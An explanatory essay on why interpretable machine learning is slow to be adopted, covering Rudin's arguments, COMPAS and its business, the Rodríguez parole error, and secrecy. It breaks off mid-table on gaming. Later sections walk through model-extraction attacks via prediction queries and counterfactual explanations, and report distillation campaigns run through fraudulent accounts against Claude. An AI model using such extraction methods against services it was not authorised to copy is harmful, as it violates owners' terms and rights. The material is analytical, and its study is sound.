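# Obstacles to adopting interpretable machine learning: commercial secrecy, harder training and the claim of hidden patterns

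## Interpretable models, black boxes and the three objections

Machine learning builds predictive models from past examples. For example, a bank has records of old loans that describe each borrower and show whether they repaid, and an algorithm searches those records for a formula that predicts whether the next applicant will repay. Courts, hospitals and lenders use such formulas in decisions about bail, treatment and credit. The people affected often cannot follow how the formula gets from the facts about them to the prediction, and sometimes the developers cannot either. Interpretable machine learning is the branch of the field that builds models people can follow.

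In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that developers should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She listed three reasons why so many people prefer opaque models: companies profit from secrecy, interpretable models take more effort to build, and opaque models seem to find patterns that simpler ones miss.

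### What makes a model interpretable

An interpretable model is one whose designer has restricted its form so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. Rudin declined to give an all-purpose definition because the useful restrictions differ between domains. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers likewise choose among many measures of predictive performance to suit the problem.

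Sparsity, a limit on the number of rules or variables, is the most common restriction for data in tables, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. It is little help with photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Another restriction, additivity, means that each variable contributes separately to a total. Monotonicity means that the prediction can move in only one direction as a variable rises. For example, an extra missed payment never lowers a borrower's estimated risk. A model can also use case-based reasoning, much as an estate agent prices a house by comparing it with similar houses that sold recently.

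The scorecard below, invented for illustration, estimates the risk that a borrower will default.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months | +3 |
| Debts exceed 40% of yearly income | +2 |
| Less than two years in current job | +1 |
| Customer of this bank for five years or more | −2 |

The bank adds the points and converts the total into a risk. A total of 0 or less means a risk under 5%, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50%, and higher totals mean higher risks. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 20%. An applicant missed a payment last spring, owes a quarter of her yearly income, started her job eleven months ago and has been a customer of the bank for eight years. Her total is 3 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 2, which means a risk of 27%, so the bank refuses her.

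She can check every step. If the missed payment is a clerical error, her true total is −1 and she should have the loan. If it is not, the total will still drop to −1 once the missed payment is more than a year old. A loan officer who knows something relevant, such as an impending inheritance, can see that it is not on the card and allow for it. The card is sparse, additive and monotone. It looks like a bank manager's rule of thumb, but a learning algorithm can choose both the conditions and the points from data. Other interpretable models show the reader much less. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which a reader sees how all the variables act together to models with a single light restriction, such as monotonicity in one variable.

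### Complicated models and secret models

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to understand, or because its owner keeps it secret. A deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, is a black box even if the developer publishes every number in it. The loan scorecard would be a black box to applicants if the bank kept it secret, although any of them could follow it in a minute. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, seems to be secret but not complicated.

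Outsiders can do more with a complicated model that is public than with one that is secret, because they know which variables it uses and can take it apart to study the pieces. With a secret model, they may be unable even to submit test cases. Many models are both secret and complicated. Rudin suggests one reason is that competitors can easily reconstruct a short formula, so an owner who wants to keep a formula secret has an incentive to make it long.

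The objection about profit concerns secrecy, so a change in the law could affect it without any advance in computing. The objections about training and hidden patterns concern complexity, so publishing a large neural network would not help answer them.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

Many developers keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, a separate account created after training to describe what the black box appears to do. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's predictions. It might produce a statement such as "people with overdue credit are more likely to default".

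Rudin begins her case against this practice by arguing that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would itself be an interpretable model, so the developer could discard the black box. Every explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader does not know whether her own case is in that 10%. Rudin concludes that the reader can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Much of this argument would not apply to a method that could reliably flag its own failures, because the reader would then know when the explanation was wrong.

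Even close agreement can mislead, because the second model may reach the same predictions from different variables. For example, the original model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in Rudin's data, so the second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the original model used race.

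The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accepts that no explanation can be both fully sound and fully understandable, but concludes only that researchers should test whether a given explanation serves its users' purpose. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people working with an AI system did better than the system alone, but explanations of single predictions helped them no more than a confidence score did. The same question applies to interpretable models, since a person can follow a calculation and still decide badly. Rudin and colleagues claim only that an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and they add that some users will rightly decide not to.

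### Training, test error and the supposed trade-off

To train a model is to search a set of candidates for the one that does best on past examples. Rudin and colleagues write the interpretable version of the search as a single objective, which the algorithm makes as small as it can:

average error on the past examples + C × (penalty for being hard to read)

For the scorecard, the penalty could be the number of lines. C is then the extra error the designer will accept to remove one line. If C is 0.01, a fifth line goes onto the card only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The designer can also impose absolute limits, such as requiring whole-number points.

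Training error is the error on the examples used in the search. The bank cares about test error, the error on new cases. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, use a model that copies the answer from the most similar past example to show how much the two can differ. The model makes no mistakes on its training data, but this is like predicting the price of a house that has already sold. It does much worse on new houses because it fits accidents of the sample as if they were regularities, a fault called overfitting.

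A theorem that Rudin and Carlson call the Occam's razor bound limits the damage. If the algorithm chooses from M candidate models using n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where test error means the expected error over all possible cases. With 10,000 old loans and 95% confidence, a choice among a million scorecards keeps the gap below 3 percentage points. A choice among 10^100 models allows a gap of nearly 11. The bound is a worst case, and complicated models often do far better than it requires, so it does not prove that simple models win. A model that is too simple will also miss real structure in the data. But the theorem does explain how a simple model can fit the old examples less closely and still predict new ones just as well.

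Many people in the field nevertheless believe that accuracy generally falls as interpretability rises. A well-known statement of this trade-off appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It asserted "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the accurate extreme and decision trees as the explainable one, but offered no data. The next day the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), showed prospective applicants a chart of the idea in a presentation also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The chart plots about fifteen techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. Neither axis has units, and the slide bears the label "Explainability (notional)".

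Rudin reprinted the chart as a "fictional depiction". She asked which algorithms and data could have produced it, and whether it was fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also objected that the chart compares algorithms on a fixed dataset, whereas in practice analysts read their results, find faults in the data and try again. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the models and reprocessing the data brought larger gains, and the most accurate predictors were ultimately sparse.

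DARPA labelled the chart honestly and meant it to mark out a region for new research to fill. Its call invited work on interpretable models as one of three strategies and even cited some of Rudin's earlier work as an example. But Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, repeated the claim almost word for word in 2019, softened by "there seems to be", beside what they called a "notional graph". Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, was still presenting a version of the chart in July 2021. By contrast, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tested the claim with users in two experiments covering five classes of algorithm, and based the advice in their title on the results.

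Interpretability may still have drawbacks. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) argues that it always does, and that a requirement to explain may push developers towards rule-based models even where machine learning predicts better. Rudin and colleagues themselves say that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially in very small models. They deny that there is evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is a broader concept than sparsity. That breadth makes their position easier to defend, but it also gives critics less to test, because a designer may choose a looser restriction whenever a tight one reduces accuracy too much.

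### The scope of the argument and the three objections

Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which means finding out what is wrong with a model or its data. In online advertising, a wrong prediction does little harm, and the developer can tolerate many of them. Rudin and colleagues also exempt cases where a person can check the output afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. Even in high-stakes work, Rudin accepts that analysts can use black boxes to find out how much accuracy is possible. She also allows that some high-stakes task may need a black box, though she had not come across one.

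The commercial objection is that a company that charges for predictions has nothing left to sell once its customers can see the formula. A lender might spend years gathering data and testing conditions to produce a good four-line model, which a rival could copy in a minute. If the law required every such model to be public, some firms would not build them, and the public would lose their benefits. Defenders of secrecy add that it prevents gaming, in which people change their inputs to get a better prediction without changing the thing predicted. They also argue that a refused applicant does not need the formula. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, may be enough. For example, it might tell her that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

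Rudin concedes most of the facts behind the objection that interpretable models are harder to train. Restrictions on a model's form usually make the search for a good one harder. If a scorecard has 20 candidate conditions and each gets a whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21^20 possible scorecards, or about 3 × 10^26, and the algorithm cannot move between them continuously. Somebody who knows the domain has to decide what counts as readable, often over several rounds. The work also tends to expose faults in the data that somebody must repair. Many organisations have no analyst trained to do any of this, and on clean data a standard black box is far less trouble. Rudin replies that in high-stakes work the harm from a flawed model outweighs the expense of the analyst's time. That is plausible if everyone affected is counted, but the organisation pays for the analyst, while the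 person harmed by the flaw is often a prisoner or a patient.

According to the objection about hidden patterns, an interpretable model may miss patterns that nobody suspected, because its designer chooses beforehand which variables and kinds of relationship it may contain. A more flexible model may pick them up. Where such patterns save lives, insisting on a readable model could lead to deaths, and people often illustrate this with a choice between an accurate robotic surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. Rudin answers that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might also find and use it. Rudin and colleagues say that the surgeon dilemma disappears once someone builds an interpretable robot. Both answers depend on a researcher's ability to build a model that is flexible enough to catch the pattern and still readable,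 so the difficulty of training is a problem here as well.

Rudin was hopeful about the computational problems and the shortage of trained researchers and available code, but she called the commercial objection a major obstacle and saw no way of avoiding it "other than through policy".

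## How a secret model earns money

A company that sells predictions usually charges per prediction or per licence. Once the model exists, another prediction costs the company almost nothing, so the price depends mainly on what the buyer could get elsewhere. Suppose a firm keeps the four-line loan scorecard secret and charges $2 to score each applicant. A bank with 100,000 applicants a year would pay it $200,000 annually. If the firm published the scorecard, the bank could add up the points in a spreadsheet and stop paying.

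The firm would also lose the sale if a university gave away a different card that predicted equally well, and secrecy could not prevent that. As Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) explains, a patent bars everyone else from using an invention for twenty years. A trade secret lasts as long as the owner can keep it, but the law does not protect the owner from a rival who independently has the same idea. The claim that interpretable models destroy profits is therefore partly about copying and partly about free substitutes. Rudin illustrates the claim with COMPAS, which has had a free substitute since 2017.

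### COMPAS and a three-rule list

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, has operated as equivant since January 2017. According to equivant's *Let's Connect the Dots*, the company belongs to Constellation Software, which is listed on the Toronto Stock Exchange.

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes the calculation as the company's manual presents it. Staff fill in a 137-item questionnaire. Software groups some of the answers into subscales, such as history of violence. It multiplies each subscale and two age variables by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparison with the local population. The manual lists the items in each subscale but not the weights. Experts based the formula on years of sociological research and did not use a learning algorithm.

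Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a short public rule could predict as well. Their algorithm, CORELS, finds the rule list with the best balance between training error and length. From records of people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
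2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after training it on the other nine. The ten lists were almost identical, and their predictions were correct for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, if a medium or high score (5 or more) counts as a prediction of arrest. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points between parts, so the half-point gap doesn't show that the lists are more accurate. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, also did not differ significantly from the lists in accuracy.

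The list and COMPAS also made similar mistakes, wrongly flagging black defendants much more often than white ones. A reader can see a likely reason in the list, which uses only age, sex and past offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues concluded that it was "not clear what value COMPAS scores possess".

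The list was built from Broward County records, and the experiment does not show how well it would do elsewhere. The comparison also reduces COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no, which discards some of the information the score gives a judge. Rudin and her co-authors have since said they do not recommend this particular list for use, but it shows that a public rule can match the secret score on the data where people had argued most about that score.

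The company had already answered a similar challenge from a January 2018 article in *Science Advances*, which reported that a scale with two questions predicted about as well as COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested the scale on the same sample, which would inflate its accuracy. It also disputed the description of COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, saying that the risk score has six and that most of the other items serve a separate purpose, identifying a person's needs. The company took the equal accuracy as further confirmation that COMPAS works. That is a reasonable defence of the score's quality, but buyers who can get the same accuracy for free need another reason to pay for COMPAS.

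In 2020, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied to *The Age of Secrecy* in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on behalf of the company behind COMPAS. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza accused the critics of confusing a complex method with a complex model, and both with secrecy. They described COMPAS as a simple logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on a small set of transformed variables, and said that every agency using it "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". The company was also trying to make the model public under a patent.

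Rudin and colleagues answered that "agency" does not include the person being scored. They also asked why the company's lawyers had worked so hard to protect the model if it was so simple, and why academics could not build one instead. By their count, the score for violent reoffending draws on at most 26 of the 137 items. The company's figure of six is probably lower because a subscale built from a dozen questions can count as one input.

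The two sides agree that COMPAS is not too complicated to understand, so the money it earns does not come from its complexity. Rudin wrote in 2019 that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published it. According to R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability*, a person could probably work out the score with pen and paper.

### Who profits and who bears the errors

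In most markets a faulty product hurts the customer, who complains or buys from someone else. Courts and prison services buy risk scores, but a wrong score hurts a prisoner, or the victim of someone a judge should not have released. Rudin argues that this weakens the designer's incentive to take care. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake on a form, while the company's income stays the same. She compares this to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

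A long form is much more likely than a short one to contain a mistake. Rudin supposes that staff enter 1% of answers wrongly. If errors are independent, a form with n fields has a 0.99ⁿ probability of containing none. For 130 fields that is 0.27, so about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

| Information required | Fields | Forms with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule list | 3 | 3% |
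| Public Safety Assessment | 9 | 9% |
| Items behind the COMPAS violence score | 26 | 23% |
| Full COMPAS questionnaire | 130 | 73% |

The 1% rate is an assumption. The 73% figure also overstates the danger to the risk score, because most of the questionnaire is not used to calculate it. For the violence score, 23% is the fairer figure, and many of those errors would barely change the result. Mistakes can also happen with a short public formula. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published formula that helps courts decide whom to release before trial, has only nine factors, but Angelino and colleagues note that officials have miscalculated it in serious cases, which led to a lawsuit.

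A single wrong answer can matter a great deal, as Washington Monthly found in the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner. In July 2016, after he had spent 26 years in prison and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, a board refused him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Neither he nor the board knew how the software calculated it. A staff member had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez compared his form with those of other prisoners and found one that differed from his only on that question. When staff changed another prisoner's answer from "yes" to "no", that man's score fell from 8 to 1.

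The coordinator who had assessed Rodríguez agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. The board granted him parole in January 2017 with the old one still on file. A state employee made the error and the state failed to correct it, so the vendor doesn't deserve all the blame. But because the weights were secret, Rodríguez needed other prisoners' help to show that the error mattered. Publishing the weights would have made his complaint easier to prove, but it would not have made anyone compensate him for his lost months, since a vendor can sell an open model and still accept no liability for its errors.

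Rudin's other example is from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google reported air quality using a machine learning model from the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as "good" and ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable answer. Because BreezoMeter's model was secret, outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. One failure does not prove that the model was generally less accurate than the free index, but people exposed to the smoke had no way to judge whether it was.

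### What the buyers pay for

Some agencies went on buying COMPAS after 2017, which suggests that a free substitute is not enough to end sales. New York State Comptroller records list a $3.1 million contract for COMPAS software that ran from November 2014 to October 2024. Riverside County in California signed an agreement in February 2022, and its *Submittal to the Board of Supervisors* (2023) lists a price of about $535,000 over five years for COMPAS licences for up to 225 users, with support and hosting. In February 2026 the county's sheriff paid Northpointe a further $9,460 for a year of youth assessment licences for 11 users, again with support and hosting, according to Govly's *Annual Compass Youth Assessment Licenses, Maintenance, and Hosting Services for Sheriff's Office* (2026).

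Northpointe's *Addendum* to its contract with Wisconsin's prison department sets fees of $750,000 for the year to June 2012. Services made up $305,000 of that, including $245,000 for 50 three-day training courses. The other $445,000 paid for software that calculated risk scores, managed cases, planned treatment, produced reports and ran assessments developed by other organisations. The formula was a small part of what Wisconsin bought, though the contract does not price it separately.

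Northpointe's secret formula did not obviously command a higher price either. El Paso County's *Automated Screening, Assessing, and Case Management System* (2014) compares three bids for a 60-user system. Northpointe asked $22,680 a year for licences and maintenance, while its rivals asked $18,500 and $32,000. The rivals' products may also have been secret, so the bids show only that Northpointe could not charge as if it had no competitors.

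The best evidence that a vendor can earn money without a secret formula comes from Riverside County. The county uses the PSA, a free formula that the vendor Northpointe does not own and that anyone can read and work out by hand in a few minutes. In 2023 the county agreed to pay Northpointe more than $120,000 for work related to the PSA: $30,740 for software that reads a defendant's criminal history and fills in the PSA automatically, and $89,700 for a study, required by California law, of how well the PSA predicts outcomes for local defendants.

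This business is still growing in California's courts. The Judicial Council of California's *Standard Amendment Coversheet* (2025) extends an agreement with equivant to October 2028. A court pays $1,500 per user for pretrial and case management software and $205 an hour for technical work. A tool that partly completes an assessment such as the PSA costs from $17,500 for a small court to $40,000 for a large one. Automatic text messages that remind defendants of their hearings cost ten cents each.

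Once an agency has moved its records and trained its staff, changing suppliers is expensive. Riverside County awarded the 2023 work without competitive bids because the new services had to run on the county's existing, Northpointe-owned platform. A vendor in that position can publish its formula without losing the customer, as long as it keeps control of the software.

Other sellers of forensic and police software have said much the same about their businesses. Washington Monthly compared two programs that match DNA from tiny or mixed samples. Mark Perlin, the developer of TrueAllele, told courts that showing his source code to defendants would let others copy it and ruin his company. But his main rival, STRmix, had a policy of showing defendants its code under a court order limiting its use, and claimed 54% of the US market. Its developer, John Buckleton, attributed its success to training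 and support. In predictive policing, HunchLab used only open-source code, revealed its input variables and shared its models with independent researchers. One of its managers said that the predictive model took up very little of the company's time, and that the value lay in gathering data and building a secure, usable interface.

These are statements by companies with a reason to advertise their openness, and STRmix showed its code to defence experts but not to the public. Still, they make it harder to accept without proof that disclosure would bankrupt a firm in the same business. Secrecy can also help a seller by hiding faults. New York City's medical examiner, which had no sales to protect, fought for years to withhold the code of a DNA program it had developed with public money. After a federal judge ordered the code's release, experts found an undisclosed function that was likely to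 help prosecutors.

The commercial objection to openness is strongest when the prediction is the whole product, which makes credit scoring a harder case for advocates of openness. A credit score can come from a points table as simple in form as the loan scorecard, and companies sell such scores while keeping the points secret. A lender that has already bought an applicant's credit file could work out the score itself if it knew the points. Score sellers have less training and case management to sell alongside the score, so publishing the points could take away most of their revenue.

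### Paying for a model that anyone can read

Somebody still has to pay for building a model. The Arnold Foundation, a charity, paid for the PSA. Microsoft gives away InterpretML, a package for training interpretable models, and makes its money from other products. A few companies sell proprietary software that trains interpretable models, so the customer can read the model but not the program that produced it. Rudin examined one such company, Interpretable AI, and was unimpressed. In results reported in 2017, its decision trees often did no better than a free method from 1984. She has also suggested paying the developer of an interpretable model a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public.

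Vendors reply that many models would never exist without secrecy. PredPol, a rival of HunchLab, kept much of its method secret. It spent six years developing its software before earning an estimated $5–6 million a year from it. An investor who expected competitors to copy the software immediately might not have paid for those six years. In *The Age of Secrecy*, Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting intellectual property encourages research, and that it seems reasonable to protect a company that spent years on something like COMPAS. But they argue that in criminal justice the incentive "was never necessary in the first place", because academics have always been willing to build such models for free.

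CORELS supports the claim that academics could supply the formula itself. It is less clear that they would also train thousands of staff, connect the model to each county's records and check every few years that it still predicts well. Agencies pay for that work whether the formula is public or secret, as Riverside County did with the PSA. The cost of this work therefore doesn't justify the vendors' secrecy, because a company can charge for it without hiding the weights.

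The argument for secrecy is more persuasive where the main expense is collecting data that nobody else has and no university or charity is likely to step in. Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might not have developed its technology if the law had required transparency. She also accepts that applying a rule against black boxes too broadly could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would do some good.

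## Whether secrecy prevents copying and gaming

A company that keeps its formula secret hopes to stop rivals from copying it and the people it scores from gaming it. But each prediction the company sells reveals something about the formula.

### Working out a formula from its predictions

Model extraction means rebuilding a hidden model, or a close copy, from its outputs for chosen inputs. This can take little work, as the loan scorecard shows. Suppose the firm that charges $2 a score keeps the points secret. A rival can still see the four yes-or-no questions on the form, so it makes up five applicants and pays for their scores.

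| Invented applicant | Risk returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment only | 50% | 0 |
| Missed payment, high debts | 88% | 2 |
| Missed payment, new job | 73% | 1 |
| Missed payment, long-standing customer | 12% | −2 |
| High debts, new job | 50% | 0 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the risk. The effects of the conditions add up on this scale, but not in percentages. High debts move an applicant with a missed payment from 0 to 2, so they are worth 2 points. A new job is worth 1 point, and being a long-standing customer is worth −2. The applicant with high debts and a new job is at 0, so someone who meets none of the conditions must start at −3, and the missed payment must be worth 3. The rival has now worked out the whole card for $10. If the form asked for the exact debt figure, the rival would need about seven more scores to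 find the 40% cut-off by repeatedly halving the range.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave the general rule. A logistic regression with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so a copier has d + 1 unknown numbers to find. Each returned probability supplies one equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Therefore, d + 1 queries are enough to determine the model, or 11 for a model with ten inputs, as long as none of the equations can be derived from the others. Inputs chosen at random almost always meet that condition.

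Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on two online machine-learning services, Amazon and BigML. They trained models in their own accounts and then attacked them as an outsider would. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes, and a credit-risk decision tree on BigML with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. Both copies matched the originals on every test input. Google's service at the time let model owners charge other users as little as $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and at that price the larger attack would have cost 74 cents. These services have changed since 2016, but the algebra still works against any seller who returns precise probabilities.

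Returning only "approve" or "refuse", without a probability, does not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, although some types of model required up to 100 times as many queries. A seller of credit scores that withheld the probability would also lose business, since lenders use it to set interest rates. Charging more per query helps only a little. At $2 each, the 1,150 queries for the credit-risk tree would cost $2,300, far less than most firms would spend on developing their own model.

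### Explanations that give the model away

Solving equations will not copy a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of cut-offs instead of adding up weights. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a way to copy trees using counterfactual explanations, which defenders of secrecy offer to refused applicants in place of the formula.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision, so the changed input lies at the edge of the region where the decision flips. For example, take a decision tree with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The attacker submits the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and receives the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second input has changed, so the tree must have a split at 0.4 on that input. The attacker cuts the square along that line and repeats the process in each piece. In the upper piece,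 the next counterfactual reveals a split at 0.7 on the first input. If a piece contains no counterfactual, every point in it must get the same prediction, and the attacker can stop searching it. Once no pieces remain to search, the copy gives the same prediction as the original for every input.

Khouna and colleagues tried this on decision trees they had trained on public data about income, credit, students and reoffending. They recovered the trees exactly, usually with orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method for trees. The advantage was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most inputs.

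The researchers also attacked random forests trained on the Broward County records. A forest of 100 trees, with almost 7,000 nodes in total, took about 130 queries on average to copy. Two earlier attacks, which train an imitation model on the counterfactuals they collect, matched forests on 98% to 100% of test cases but could not guarantee an exact copy. The researchers ran these attacks with a fixed 3,000 queries, so the comparison does not show how few queries the earlier attacks needed.

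Just 130 queries can capture 7,000 nodes because the trees in a large forest largely repeat one another, and a single smaller tree can often make identical predictions. The Broward data also had only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no, which leaves few distinct regions to discover. In these tests, doubling the number of nodes raised the number of queries by only about 30%.

The worst case is much harder for the attacker. If input j has sⱼ cut-offs, the cut-offs divide the space of possible inputs into (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) boxes, and the attack may need nearly twice that many queries. With ten inputs and five cut-offs on each, there are about 60 million boxes, and the attack may need about 121 million queries. Khouna and colleagues proved that no other method of repeatedly dividing the space can guarantee to do better. But this worst case assumes a tree deliberately arranged to be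 as hard as possible to copy, and an owner cannot count on getting one by training on ordinary data.

The attack also assumes that the service finds the exact nearest counterfactual inside any region the attacker names. A bank that sends one approximate explanation to each real applicant reveals much less. A public website that calculates explanations on demand comes closer to meeting the assumption, and the earlier attacks built good imitations even from approximate counterfactuals.

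Applicants may not gain much from these explanations in return. In the earlier example, the woman the bank refused scored 2 because she had a missed payment and a new job. If she had been in her job for two years, she would have scored 1 and received the loan. A counterfactual explanation could therefore tell her to wait thirteen months. That explanation would be true, but if the missed payment was a clerical error, it would direct her attention to her time in the job instead of the error.

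Rudin also objects that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest one for a particular person, because one applicant can pay off a debt tomorrow while another can more easily wait. Nor does the counterfactual show a loan officer how much weight to give something they know that is not on the form. The applicant and the officer could work these things out from the full card.

A published model is still easier to copy than a secret one. A rival can copy a published scorecard for free, without submitting suspicious queries or breaking a contract. An owner who keeps the scorecard secret can limit who submits cases, watch for unusual patterns and close accounts. But if anyone can query a small model, keeping it secret may add only a few dollars to the cost of copying it.

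### Reconstructing COMPAS without queries

Secrecy protects a model better when outsiders cannot submit their own cases. Agencies run COMPAS under licence, so researchers have had to work from the scores of real defendants. In *The Age of Secrecy*, Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the formula from the Broward County records.

They began with age. According to the company's manual, the score is a sum in which a higher age, or a higher age at first arrest, lowers the total and everything else can only raise it. A person with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one should therefore have about the lowest possible score for their age. If a researcher plots every defendant's score against age, the lowest scores at each age should show the contribution of age alone. This works even without most of the questionnaire data, as long as the sample includes enough people with the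 lowest-scoring answers.

The manual gives an equation in which age has a single weight, so the edge should have been a straight line, but it was bent. For the general reoffending score, each extra year of age lowered the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The researchers fitted this curve using the roughly 100 people who lay close enough to the edge.

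The shape of the curve mattered because the news organisation ProPublica had assumed a straight line for age when it concluded that black defendants received higher COMPAS scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so a mistake about age could look like an effect of race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve, adding race to their most accurate model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506 on the raw scale. They suggested that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, apart from race's links with age and criminal history.

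The researchers could not work out much more of the score. Past offences explained surprisingly little of what remained, and they had none of the answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drug use. Some people with long or serious records had the lowest possible risk score, and the researchers could not tell whether this came from a data error or from the formula itself.

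The company replied in 2020 that the equation in its manual was a "clearly informal description" and that its inputs counted arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the work with arrests, a clearer edge appeared for criminal history too. They thought cleaner data might let them recover that part of the formula, but they cannot check any of their results against the original.

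COMPAS remains largely uncopied, but this may be weak evidence that secrecy protects it. The free three-rule list is just as accurate in Broward County, so a rival has little reason to reconstruct the secret formula. The secrecy also made public discussion of the score worse. Journalists and academics argued for years about whether it used race, and the company could have settled much of the argument by publishing one equation.

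### Copying what a large model can do

In February 2026 the artificial intelligence company Anthropic reported attempts to copy its Claude models, which are far more complicated than any scorecard. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms of service. MiniMax conducted over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The laboratories targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as writing code, using software tools and working through problems in several steps.

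Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

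These are one company's findings about its competitors, and the company used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes similar disclosures by OpenAI and Google in the same month. The article calls for sanctions against the laboratories but acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily measure how much ability a campaign transfers.

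Distillation produces a model that gives similar answers to the kinds of question in its training data, but its internal numbers differ from the original's and it may behave quite differently on other questions. The rival in the loan example needed five queries for an exact copy, whereas 16 million exchanges with Claude could yield only a partial imitation. Complexity therefore protects the exact model, which supports Rudin's suspicion that owners have a reason to make their formulas long. It protects the business less, because a competitor who wants to sell coding help needs a model that writes good code, not an exact replica of Claude.

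### Causes and proxies

Gaming is a different danger from copying because an applicant needs to know only which of her inputs to change, not the whole formula. Whether this harms the lender depends largely on whether the input helps cause repayment or is only correlated with it.

Suppose a lender profits only if at least 85% of its borrowers repay. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 pass its secret test, and 90% of them would repay. The other 500 fail, and 70% of them would repay. The lender accepts the first group, and 450 of the 500 repay. It then publishes the test, and 300 typical members of the second group change their behaviour to pass.

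| What the test measures | Repayment by the 300 | Loans repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls per week, with no effect on repayment | 70% | 660 of 800 | 82.5% |
| Debts, which cause half the gap in repayment | 80% | 690 of 800 | 86.3% |
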